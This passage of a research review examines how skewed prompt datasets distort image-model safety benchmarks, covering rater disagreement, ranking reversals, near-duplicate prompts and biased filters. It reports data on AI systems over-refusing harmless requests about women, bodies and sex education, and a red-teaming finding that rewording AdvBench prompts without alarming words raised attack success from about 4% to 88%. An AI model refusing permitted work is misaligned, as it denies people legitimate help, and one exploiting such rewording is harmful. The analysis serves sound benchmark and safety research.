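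Women found the images more harmful than men did, with average scores of 1.08 and 0.85 for harm to themselves. If a woman and a man of the same age group and ethnicity rate images on the same topic, there is a 0.55 probability that the woman's score will be higher, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gap was smaller for harm to others, with averages of 1.33 for women and 1.24 for men and a probability of 0.52. Ethnicity made a bigger difference than gender. For harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average score of 1.2 and White raters 0.77, with a 0.57 probability that the Black rater's score would be higher.

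These differences are real but small beside the disagreement within each group. Agreement among all the raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men, so two women disagree about as much as a woman and a man do. When the team simulated panels of five raters, for each type of harm the women's panels flagged between 9 and 14 pairs that the men's panels passed, which is at most about 6% of the pairs of any type. Hiring more women would make a panel somewhat stricter, but relying on one or two raters per image is a larger problem than the raters' gender.

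The raters may also differ from the public. All lived in the United States or Britain and had volunteered for studies with harmful content. They could skip any image after reading the prompt. If the people who found an image most upsetting skipped it more often, the average ratings are too low, and the gap between women and men could be too small or too large.

Language models are not yet a convincing replacement for human raters. Rastogi and colleagues had a small version of Google's Gemma model rate the same pairs, and its ratings had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.02). Telling it to answer as a member of a particular demographic group raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still weak. A larger model might do better.

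DIVE compares women and men as raters, so it does not show whether people judge images of women more harshly than similar images of men. The ratings are public, and anyone could compare those for prompts about women with those for prompts about men, but the images would differ in other ways, as the photos in the detector audits did. The raters also saw the prompt before the image, and a suggestive prompt may have made a harmless image look worse. To separate the prompt's effect from the image's, a team could show the same image to two groups of raters, one with the prompt and one without.

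## How does the skew change benchmark scores and rankings?

Even with a perfect detector, a benchmark's score would depend on its mix of prompts. Repetitive prompts also make the score less precise than the dataset's size suggests, and a model or filter may react to a few familiar words instead of to the harm.

### How the mix of prompts changes a ranking

Sexual content makes up 49% of the prompts in the pool that Bavalatti and colleagues assembled, and about 66% of the non-benign ones (49 / 74.4). Suppose two image models are tested on a benchmark with that mix. Model A is good at avoiding sexual pictures, while model B does better on everything else.

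| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate on sexual prompts | 10% | 30% |
| Unsafe rate on other prompts | 40% | 15% |
| Total if 66% of prompts are sexual | 20.2% | 24.9% |
| Total if both groups count equally | 25.0% | 22.5% |

Model A looks safer on the skewed benchmark (0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 40% = 20.2%), but model B looks safer with equal weights. They tie when sexual prompts make up about 56% of the total, because A's 20-point lead on those prompts offsets B's 25-point lead on the rest.

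The same reversal happens with real safeguards. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SafeGen and UCE. SafeGen targets sexually explicit pictures and comes from the team behind SafeGenExplicit56k. UCE edits a model's weights to suppress chosen concepts. The last column below gives sexual prompts a 66% share and divides the rest equally among the other three categories.

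| | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | Equal weights | 66% sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 2.49% | 10.45% | 32.34% | 8.46% | 13.44% | 7.5% |
| UCE | 13.93% | 7.46% | 17.41% | 5.47% | 11.07% | 12.6% |

UCE has the lower unsafe rate if all four categories count equally, but SafeGen has the lower rate once sexual prompts make up more than about 38% of the prompts. SafeGen does almost nothing on political prompts, where its unsafe rate is half a point below the 32.84% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safeguard.

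The percentages fit a test with about 200 images per category. If so, UCE's overall lead of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance, but the gaps on sexual and political prompts are too large to be. The source of the political prompts is also unclear. Jing and colleagues describe all four categories as part of I2P, but I2P has no political category, so someone must have relabelled some prompts or added new ones.

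The mix of categories can't reverse the order of two models if one does at least as well as the other in every category. PromptSafe, the team's own method, has the lowest or joint lowest unsafe rate in all four categories, so no weighting can put another method ahead of it. *HINTBench* (2026), which tests how well models spot risks in records of what AI agents did, has 400 unsafe records and 136 safe ones in its main set. Rankings stayed largely the same when the researchers cut the unsafe records to 136. That test changed the balance of safe and unsafe records rather than harm categories, but the same logic applies. The mix matters most when models have different strengths, which is likely if some of their safeguards target only one kind of harm.

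Equal weights are also a choice, because they imply that users make every kind of request equally often. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. In their example, this makes sexual requests a bigger weakness than violent ones for Claude 3 Haiku, an older chat model from Anthropic. The model failed to refuse 19.4% of requests about violence and extremism and 15.2% of sexual ones, but sexual requests made up 5.93% of the conversations in WildChat and violent ones only 0.79%. For every 10,000 requests with that mix, the model would let through about 90 sexual requests and 15 violent ones.

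Yu and colleagues' published table reverses the order of these two categories, giving violence a figure about ten times that for sexual content. Neither of those figures follows from their formula, but the ones given here do. Even the correct figures don't account for how severe each harm is. An erotic story about two invented adults counts as much as advice on building a bomb, and only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity.

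When a benchmark combines several datasets, its makers also have to decide whether to average over prompts or over datasets. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper on testing the security of language models, reports both averages and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at each dataset separately. In the pool of eight image datasets, an average over prompts gives SafeGenExplicit56k 47% of the weight and SneakyPrompt, which has only 200 prompts, 0.2%. An average over datasets gives each dataset 12.5%, so one SneakyPrompt prompt counts as much as 280 captions from SafeGenExplicit56k.

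### Repeated prompts

AdvBench, a benchmark for chat models, has 520 prompts, but many of them are nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter turned each prompt into a vector with the language model that Bavalatti and colleagues had used for image prompts. They scored the similarity of every pair as 1 minus the cosine distance, so identical prompts score 1.

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, meaning no other prompt was that similar. In an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of maths problems, nearly 94% were unique. Even at 0.99, more than 11% of AdvBench prompts were almost exact copies. HarmBench was much less repetitive, and 16% of its prompts had a match at 0.85.

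AdvBench contains more different requests than the 57 prompts in that 11%, because the other prompts form groups that each represent at least one request. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter merged prompts with a similarity above 0.9 and kept one from each group, which left 207 of the 520. The same step removed none of HarmBench's 200 prompts. Some of the merged prompts may have been different requests, since many prompts in these datasets begin with the same words, which raises their similarity even if one is about fraud and the other about burglary.

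Repetition makes a score less certain. If a model fails on a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of its unsafe rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points with 520 prompts and 3.5 with 207. A 95% interval would therefore be about 7 points either side of the score instead of 4. If two models each had a rate near 50%, they would have to differ by almost 10 points, not 6, before a tester could rule out chance by the usual standard. (Comparing the models prompt by prompt can reduce both numbers.)

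The 3.5 points assume that a model always gives the same result for every prompt in a group. If near-duplicates sometimes get different results, they add some information. For groups of equal size m, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. AdvBench's groups have an average of about 2.5 prompts. If ρ is 0, all 520 prompts count, and if ρ is 1, only 207 do. With a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 296 and the standard error 2.9 points.

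Unequal group sizes increase the standard error further. Suppose one request appears in 100 of the 520 prompts and the other 420 are spread evenly over 206 groups. If a model treats all the prompts in a group alike, its result on that one request determines almost a fifth of the score, and the standard error rises to 10 points.

Large image datasets can give an even more misleading impression of precision. For the 55,993 captions in SafeGenExplicit56k, the simple formula gives a standard error of only 0.2 points. If the captions came in groups of 100 (a hypothetical size) and every caption in a group produced the same result, there would be about 560 independent tests and a standard error of 2.1 points. A tester would learn little more about the model from another 10,000 captions of a woman on a bed.

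Golchin and Wetter warn that small samples from these datasets can also be misleading. A researcher who tests a safeguard on part of AdvBench may draw several versions of a request that the safeguard happens to handle well. The score then overstates the safeguard's performance, and the researcher can't tell this from the number of prompts.

### Words that trigger refusals

Repetition also makes a few words and phrases stand out in AdvBench and HarmBench, including "commit", "without getting caught", and words about stealing and hacking. Before counting, Golchin and Wetter removed common words (probably including "her" and "his"), "people", and instructions to the model such as "write" and "generate". Their counts are therefore a good guide to the datasets' crime vocabulary but a poor guide to whom the datasets mention.

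Golchin and Wetter argue that people with bad intentions rarely write so openly, and that the datasets therefore test whether models recognise alarming words. They don't compare the prompts with a log of real attacks, and their claim about how people write is too broad, since Grok's users openly asked it to remove women's clothes. Still, someone planning a fraud has more reason to disguise a request than someone who has just seen a chatbot publicly comply with a request to undress a stranger.

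Ten chat models refused far less often when prompts contained no overtly alarming words, and the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

GPT-5.1 both reworded the prompts and judged the replies, so any error in how it identifies harmful requests could affect both steps. The rewording may also have made some requests less specific or less serious in tone, and a model might answer them for that reason. The difference in scoring can't explain the rise, because the judge used a stricter rule for the reworded prompts, whose replies had to be practical as well as unsafe.

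The judge's exact instructions probably don't explain it either. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six chat models on HarmBench with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Six models form 15 pairs, so two rankings differed on the order of fewer than one pair on average. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while those in the middle sometimes swapped.

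Changing the judge model could matter more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six language models as judges on about 350 safety prompts and found that their disagreement varied with the kind of harm. A benchmark's mix of harms can therefore affect how reliable its judge is.

The AdvBench result is only indirect evidence about gendered words, because "steal," unlike "woman," already suggests wrongdoing. Tests with harmless requests are needed to show whether filters treat the two words similarly.

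### The same models on different prompt sets

The choice of dataset can change a score even if every prompt concerns the same harm. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) tested a classifier that reads prompts and flags sexual ones. With the image model Z-Image, the classifier caught 45.67% of the unsafe prompts from MMA Diffusion but 10.87% of those among I2P's nudity prompts. A company using this filter could report that it stops almost half of such requests or about one in nine, depending on which dataset it used.

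One likely reason is that I2P consists of ordinary users' prompts, few of which contain openly toxic language. But explicit words can't be the whole explanation, since the method behind MMA Diffusion removes sensitive words. The classifier's rate on P4D was 12.21%, close to its rate on I2P. This is consistent with the suspicion that the two datasets share many prompts.

The overall average in that paper also depends on how the prompt sets are weighted. A simple average of the rates for the six nudity sets and two violence sets would be 23.5%. The reported 24.95% comes from averaging the rates within each harm first, so that nudity and violence count equally. The gap is small here because the classifier performed fairly similarly on the two harms.

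In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared seven image models on prompts with very different origins. Two are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which are diffusion models and make a picture by gradually removing random noise. The other five are language models that can also produce images.

The prompts came from four sources:

- Lexica: 404 prompts that earlier researchers found with 66 keywords.
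- 4chan: 500 toxic posts from the anonymous message board, chosen because they resemble image captions.
- I2P: 220 prompts whose images had already triggered an NSFW flag.
- Template: 30 alarming phrases inserted into the same sentence about "a person".

Each model made ten images per prompt, and a classifier judged every image. The table gives the average share of unsafe images.

| Model | I2P | Lexica | 4chan | Template |
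|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 10.7% | 18.7% | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 4.7% | 21.6% | 7.6% | 43.0% |
| Bagel | 21.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% | 62.0% |
| Janus | 14.3% | 20.0% | 10.7% | 39.0% |
| Janus Pro | 14.4% | 31.4% | 14.1% | 70.0% |
| TokenFlow | 8.2% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 39.7% |
| VILA-U | 20.2% | 34.5% | 38.7% | 60.7% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has an unsafe rate of 1.2% on the 4chan prompts and 41% on the template prompts. The worst model is Bagel on I2P, VILA-U on Lexica and 4chan, and Janus Pro on the template prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large looks worse than its Turbo version on I2P but much better on 4chan.

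Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The 8-point gap between Janus Pro and Bagel could well be chance, since there were only 30 template prompts. The classifier used for the table also agreed with human labels on only 73.5% of a sample of 400 images, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, the team's main classifier.

Leng and colleagues also report the moderation tool's scores after a separate NSFW filter had blocked some of the images. In those results, Turbo does better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on 4chan too, so the reversal between these two models depends on the classifier or the filter. But Bagel and Janus Pro do switch order, with Bagel doing better on I2P (7.3% against 12.1%) and worse on 4chan (14.4% against 10.0%).

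The overall ranking is steadier than the rankings for individual sources. When the rates in the table are averaged with equal weight for each source, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large ranks safest and VILA-U least safe. Weighting the sources by number of prompts doesn't change the order of the seven models. Mixing sources can therefore protect a ranking from the quirks of one dataset, although the combined prompts may not resemble real use.

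Damaged images are another explanation for the 1.2% on 4chan, besides safety. For 50 of the 4chan prompts, Leng and colleagues counted the images that contained garbled shapes or just the text of the prompt. These made up 80% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images and none of VILA-U's. The moderation tool classed 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Harmless versions of the prompts produced almost as many damaged images, so the model was probably struggling with the language instead of avoiding harm.

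If 80% of its images across all the 4chan prompts were damaged, and none of the damaged images counted as unsafe, about 6% of its intact images would be unsafe. VILA-U's rate of 38.7% would then be about 6 times as high, rather than over 30 times. The 50 prompts had unusually complex language, so the damage rate for the whole set may be lower.

### What a nudity test can show

Papers on image safeguards often test them on nudity prompts from I2P and other datasets and use NudeNet to score the results. In the nudity test of *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), an image counts as "safe" if NudeNet detects no exposed female breasts, female genitals, male genitals or anus. A picture of clothed people stabbing each other would also count as safe. The paper has a separate test for violence, but a reader who sees only the nudity score could easily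 mistake it for a general safety score.

Such a test can show whether a safeguard reduces visible nudity, as long as every safeguard is tested with the same prompts, labels and threshold. That is useful to a company whose users complain about getting nude pictures they never asked for. Using several datasets makes the result more convincing. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses five, although two of them, I2P and P4D, may overlap.

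Scores from different papers are harder to compare because the papers define exposure differently. *Test-Time Scaling* counts an image as exposed if NudeNet gives any label on the paper's list a probability of at least 0.5. Meng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7 and also count exposed buttocks, so the same image can fail one test and pass the other.

Using NudeNet both to steer an image model and to judge the results creates another problem, because the safeguard may learn to produce whatever nudity NudeNet misses. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out this circularity and adds LLaVA and GPT-4o as judges. GPT-4o declined to score some unsafe images, so the researchers counted every image it declined as unsafe. This cautious rule could penalise a safeguard for harmless images that GPT-4o declined by mistake.

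The nudity prompts are also a small part of I2P, since the searches for sexual content produced at most about 21% of its prompts. A model that produced no unsafe images for that 21% could still have an unsafe rate anywhere from 0 to 79% on the whole of I2P.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of result for its method of retraining Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nudity detections fell by 98%, from 646 to 15, while the share of inappropriate content fell by 63%, from 48.9% to 18.07%. Similarly, in the comparison by Jing and colleagues, SafeGen cut the unsafe rate by 97% on sexual prompts and by 65% on average across the four categories.

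A good nudity score is some evidence that a model is safer in other ways too. Kumar and colleagues trained most versions of their model with nudity prompts as the only unsafe ones, and inappropriate content still fell across I2P's seven categories. But the benefit doesn't always extend to other harms, as SafeGen's failure on political pictures shows. TokenFlow, a more extreme case, can't produce explicit images, so Leng and colleagues left it out of an experiment on sexual images. It would probably do very well on a nudity test, yet almost 40% of its images for the template prompts were unsafe.

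Reporting nudity results separately from those for other harms avoids much of this confusion. Meng and colleagues give one score for nudity and another that also uses Q16, a classifier for a broader range of unsafe images. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) uses the same two classifiers on all of I2P, with three images per prompt. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) treats nudity and the wider set of harms as separate tasks with different measures.

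Even as a measure of nudity, the score can depend on whether a model draws women or men. Leng and colleagues gave four language-based models, all but TokenFlow, ten sexual prompts that didn't mention gender. Women made up 80% of the people in Bagel's images and 18% of those in Janus Pro's. Each model made only 100 images, but the difference is very large. If every image showed one topless person and the gender ratios stayed the same, a check using the four NudeNet labels would fail 80% of Bagel's images and 18% of Janus Pro's.

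## What happens to harmless requests about women and bodies?

Researchers call the refusal or blocking of harmless requests over-refusal. A model that refuses every request about women will have a very low unsafe rate, because it will never produce a sexualised picture of a woman, but it will also refuse a midwife's request for a poster about breastfeeding.

### How a filter learns the wrong word

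Suppose a team trains a filter on 5,000 unsafe prompts and 5,000 safe ones. The word "woman" appears in 2,000 of the unsafe prompts, many of which are captions of explicit pictures, but in only 200 of the safe ones. If the filter blocked every prompt containing the word, ten out of eleven blocks would be correct on this data. Among real users, perhaps one in a hundred prompts about women is harmful, so 99 out of 100 blocks would be wrong. A benchmark of only the unsafe prompts would show 2,000 correct blocks and no wrong ones.

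Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem early and clearly in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 19% for "Muslim" and 9.6% for "feminist", which matches the average. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* makes a broader claim about the company's Perspective moderation tool, that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion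 and gender were labelled toxic. Among the 13 terms for which Dixon and colleagues give frequencies, that would be true only of "gay" and perhaps "queer".

The mistake would barely have shown up in results on the ordinary test set. Of its 31,866 comments, about 160 would contain "gay", and fewer than 70 of those would be harmless. If the classifier had wrongly flagged all of these harmless comments, its overall false positive rate would have risen by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

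Dixon and colleagues therefore built a second test from templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". They filled the templates with about 50 identity terms, which gave 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. This let them calculate a false positive rate for each term, FPR_t, and compare it with the rate for the whole test, FPR. Their summary measure adds up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

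A classifier that treated all the terms alike would score 0.

To correct the problem, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms. It assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. It also matched them to the comments by length, since toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier might otherwise have learned that only long texts with "gay" are harmless. A control version got 4,620 random passages instead.

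With the chosen passages, the sum of differences fell from 74.13 to 52.94, an improvement that still left most of the gap. With the random ones, it rose slightly, to 77.72. With about 50 terms, the sum for one classifier can't exceed 50, so these totals presumably cover all ten training runs of each version. If so, the chosen passages reduced the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

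On ordinary comments, the correction lowered the probability that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one only from 0.960 to 0.959. Most of the false positives it removed were therefore not needed to catch toxic comments.

Templates are short and artificial, so a classifier could behave differently on real text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) followed up with a large set of real comments that crowdworkers had labelled for mentions of identity. The equivalent for an image filter would be a set of harmless prompts about women and bodies, similar in length to the captions of explicit pictures.

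### The DALL·E 2 training filter

A filter can also remove images of women from the training data before a model is trained. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image model DALL·E 2. The company set the filter to catch nearly all of these images, even if it also removed many acceptable ones, because a model can learn from more data later but has trouble forgetting. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of what it removed broke no rule.

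To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. When prompted for a chief executive, the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 9%. That seems too small to explain a shift from mostly men to almost only men. The filter may have removed a much larger share of the pictures of women in business, or the model may have amplified a small change in its data.

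OpenAI offered two possible reasons for the imbalance. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both. The caption counts aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. Someone would have to check a few hundred of the removed pictures of women and of men and count the harmless ones in each group.

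OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its own example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and used the weight

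P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad types of picture that had become too rare. A more powerful classifier might instead have learned exactly what the filter removes.

After reweighting, the changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions. But reweighting can't restore images that the filter removed. If the filter had removed every photo of breastfeeding, the model couldn't learn what breastfeeding looks like from the remaining photos of women, however they were weighted.

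### Blocked words for the body

Some services have banned specific words. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* reported that Midjourney rejected prompts containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" or "vulva". Seven of these nine refer to women's bodies or pregnancy. Midjourney called the ban a temporary measure against shocking or gory images, so its stated concern went beyond pornography.

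The Intercept (2023) reports that Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, ran into the ban when she wanted a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. It also reports that OpenAI's DALL-E rejected the prompt "abortion pills".

A list written by people can therefore cause the same kind of mistake as a classifier with skewed training data. Midjourney relied on a list of banned words until May 2023, and the large services now mostly use programs that check the whole prompt, the finished image or both. Published retests of those nine terms are hard to find, so it is unclear how many of them still get harmless prompts blocked.

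### Harmless prompts on sexual topics

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures over-refusal in image models with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of them by adapting harmless questions that chat models tend to refuse. In the sexual category, one prompt is for an image of a school nurse handing out leaflets on safe sex. Gemini also rewrote a sample of the prompts into harmful versions.

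| Model | Harmless sexual prompts refused | Harmful sexual prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% | 29.1% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 34.0% | 98.5% | 18.5% |
| DALL·E 3, website | 36.5% | 100.0% | 51.7% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% | 35.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% |

Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that models were likely to refuse, so Imagen 3's 68% refusal rate does not apply to ordinary requests about sex education. They tried each prompt eight times on another model, Chameleon, and kept it only if Chameleon refused often enough. Sexual prompts needed at least one refusal, while prompts about illegal activities needed eight. Imagen 3 still refused more of the sexual prompts (68% against 48%), so stricter selection does not explain its higher refusal rate for them.

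Mislabelled prompts don't explain the result either. Gemini had labelled 94 of 100 hand-checked sexual prompts as harmless, and people disagreed about only three of those 94.

The reason for the refusals is less clear, particularly for FLUX1.1 Pro, which the team ran at its strictest setting. It makes a picture first and blacks it out if a checker flags it. As with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, the refusal rate doesn't distinguish the checker's mistakes from cases where the model drew something explicit. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may behave differently.

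Having a language model reword the prompts helped only somewhat. Imagen 3's refusals of harmless sexual prompts fell from 68% to 50.5%, but only 66.2% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. Even when the model doesn't refuse, a teacher who asks for a leaflet on contraception may get a picture of a generic health class instead.

OVERT does not compare prompts about women with prompts about men. The closest evidence comes second-hand from *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which reports that Balestri audited ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content. This fits the pattern in the older cases, but requests about women and men can differ in many ways besides gender.

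### How refusals change other scores

If a model refuses some of the prompts in a test, its score covers only the prompts it answered. Statisticians would treat the refused prompts as missing data. They distort the score little if they are a random sample of the test, but refusals are usually concentrated in certain kinds of prompts.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often image models fall back on stereotypes when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified, such as the race of a person running on a track. The test used 1,831 neutral prompts and requested three images for each. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return 18 of the 5,493 images. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of requests. Its failure rate was 44.0% for requests about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions.

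Nano Banana 2 seems to have refused gender prompts less often. Based on the number of prompts in each category, race, religion and professions account for about 1,020 of the 1,165 missing images. Even if all the others were for gender prompts, the model would have refused only about 13% of those prompts. But the categories can be misleading. The dataset counts a request for a picture of the social environment for women in Bangladesh under race, and the model refused it three times.

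Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average score of four models, 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher means more stereotyped. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 3.22 and GPT Image 2 scored 3.49. Dai and colleagues point out that Nano Banana 2's average covers a different set of prompts. Its average would be 2.49 if all its missing images had scored 0, and 3.55 if they had all scored 5.

Those limits are too wide to prove any ranking, but we can calculate what the missing images would have to average to change the ranking. Nano Banana 2 would tie with Stable Diffusion 3 if its missing images averaged 3.42, which is quite plausible. It would tie with GPT Image 2 if they averaged 4.68, which is much less likely. We could also compare models only on the prompts that all of them answered, but this would leave out many of the prompts about race.

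A test of gender bias can have the same problem with far fewer refusals. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how often the models draw men when asked for pictures of people in various professions. Amazon's Titan refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly for authority figures. If Titan would have drawn men in those roles, its measured share of men is too low. Its share over all 75 prompts could fall anywhere in a range of 12 percentage points, depending on what the nine missing images would have shown.

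A low overall refusal rate offers little reassurance, because refusals can be concentrated in a few topics. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 8,960 prompts about everyday life in different countries to three image services. DALL-E 3 failed to answer only 152 (1.7%), but most of those were political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries. Only 620 prompts combined politics with a named country or region. If all 152 refusals were among them, DALL-E 3 would have refused about a quarter of that group.

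Urman and colleagues also retried refused prompts up to five times and recorded a block only if every attempt failed. This is a sensible way to collect as many images as possible, but it undercounts refusals. A service that refuses a harmless prompt half the time would be recorded as blocking it less than 4% of the time, even though half its users would be refused on their first try.

Models used to rate content can also refuse. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used a Gemini model to rate videos, and the model's own safety layer blocked about 1.1% of the material. In one part of the study, the block rate reached about 4.8% for nudity and body exposure and was close to zero for gambling, although these rates rest on only 23 blocks. Harmful material about bodies was therefore the most likely to go uncounted. Treating all the missing ratings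 as harmful, or all as harmless, moved the main results by no more than three percentage points, so the conclusions held.

How testers count refusals can reverse a safety ranking. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested whether image models produce hateful pictures of human-like animals. GPT Image 2 returned an image for 66.6% of text prompts, and every one was hateful. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned an image for 99.0%, and 99.6% of those were hateful. GPT Image 2 is therefore slightly worse as a share of images returned, but much better as a share of all requests, where 66.6% produced a hateful image against 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of all requests is the better measure of how much harm gets through. Refusing harmless prompts would be a failure, so testers need a separate figure for those prompts.

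Even counting refusals can be difficult. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) used error messages to identify blocked prompts. Google's Nano Banana had no message for a content block, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors instead. Any technical fault that produced the same message would also be counted as a blocked prompt.

### When are false positives worth it?

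A provider can have good reasons to block harmless requests. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, OpenAI's researchers wanted to filter sexual content because it could disproportionately harm women. Grok is an example of what can happen when safeguards are weak.

The argument depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_m the cost of missing a harmful request and C_b the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better than allowing if p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_b, or

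p > C_b / (C_b + C_m)

If allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a provider should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. For sexual pictures of children or of real people who never agreed to them, a ratio of 99 is easy to defend, and many people would go much higher. For an erotic picture of an invented adult, made for the person who asked for it, the ratio could be close to 1, so a single threshold for all "sexual content" can't be right for both.

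At a ratio of 99, even the filter that blocks every prompt containing "woman" would do as much good as harm in the example where one in a hundred is harmful. But the formula only compares blocking with doing nothing, and a provider has other options. A filter that can distinguish a garden portrait from a request to undress someone would prevent the same harm while blocking far fewer harmless requests. The word filter would also miss requests that, like many of those to Grok, use only "her".

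The OVERT results can be used to roughly compare how two systems would handle 1,000 requests on sexual topics, 100 of them harmful. At the measured rates, Imagen 3 would refuse all 100 harmful requests and 612 of the 900 harmless ones. DALL·E 3's API would refuse 98 or 99 harmful requests and 306 harmless ones. Imagen 3 would therefore stop one or two more harmful requests but block about 306 more harmless ones. The difference on harmful requests could be due to chance, because it comes from three prompts out of 200.

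This does not prove that Imagen 3 was too strict, because Cheng and colleagues left out prompts that people had disguised to get past a filter, and Imagen 3's caution might help there. They also found that, across models and types of harm, systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). But the two systems were almost equally good at refusing openly harmful sexual prompts, while one refused twice as many harmless ones, so some of the false positives were avoidable, at least for requests of this kind.

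To justify a stricter filter, a provider would need to show what it prevents that a more precise filter would not. The provider could run both filters on the same real requests, let only the stricter one act, and have people check a random sample of the requests on which the two disagree. Testing both on a separate sample of disguised requests would show whether the stricter filter is better at stopping people who try to evade it. The provider should also report mistaken blocks by subject, because a filter with a low overall false positive rate could still block most requests for pictures of a cervix or most nudes in a museum's collection.

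## How can an analysis of the text show that a word is an artefact?

When a filter blocks harmless requests about women, its training data may be the cause. The word "woman" may be frequent, or closely tied to the label "unsafe", only because of how the dataset was built. Six tests can help an analyst check for this. The analyst needs the prompts, their labels and a record of each prompt's source dataset, but no image model or data on victims. The order of the tests matters because copied prompts and uneven sources would distort the later ones.

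### Remove one source at a time

The simplest test is to drop each source in turn and recalculate. SafeGenExplicit56k is the obvious source to start with in the pool that Bavalatti and colleagues assembled, because it supplies 55,993 of the 119,561 prompts (46.8%). The review doesn't give how many of these are sexual, so suppose again that 90% are, or 50,394 prompts.

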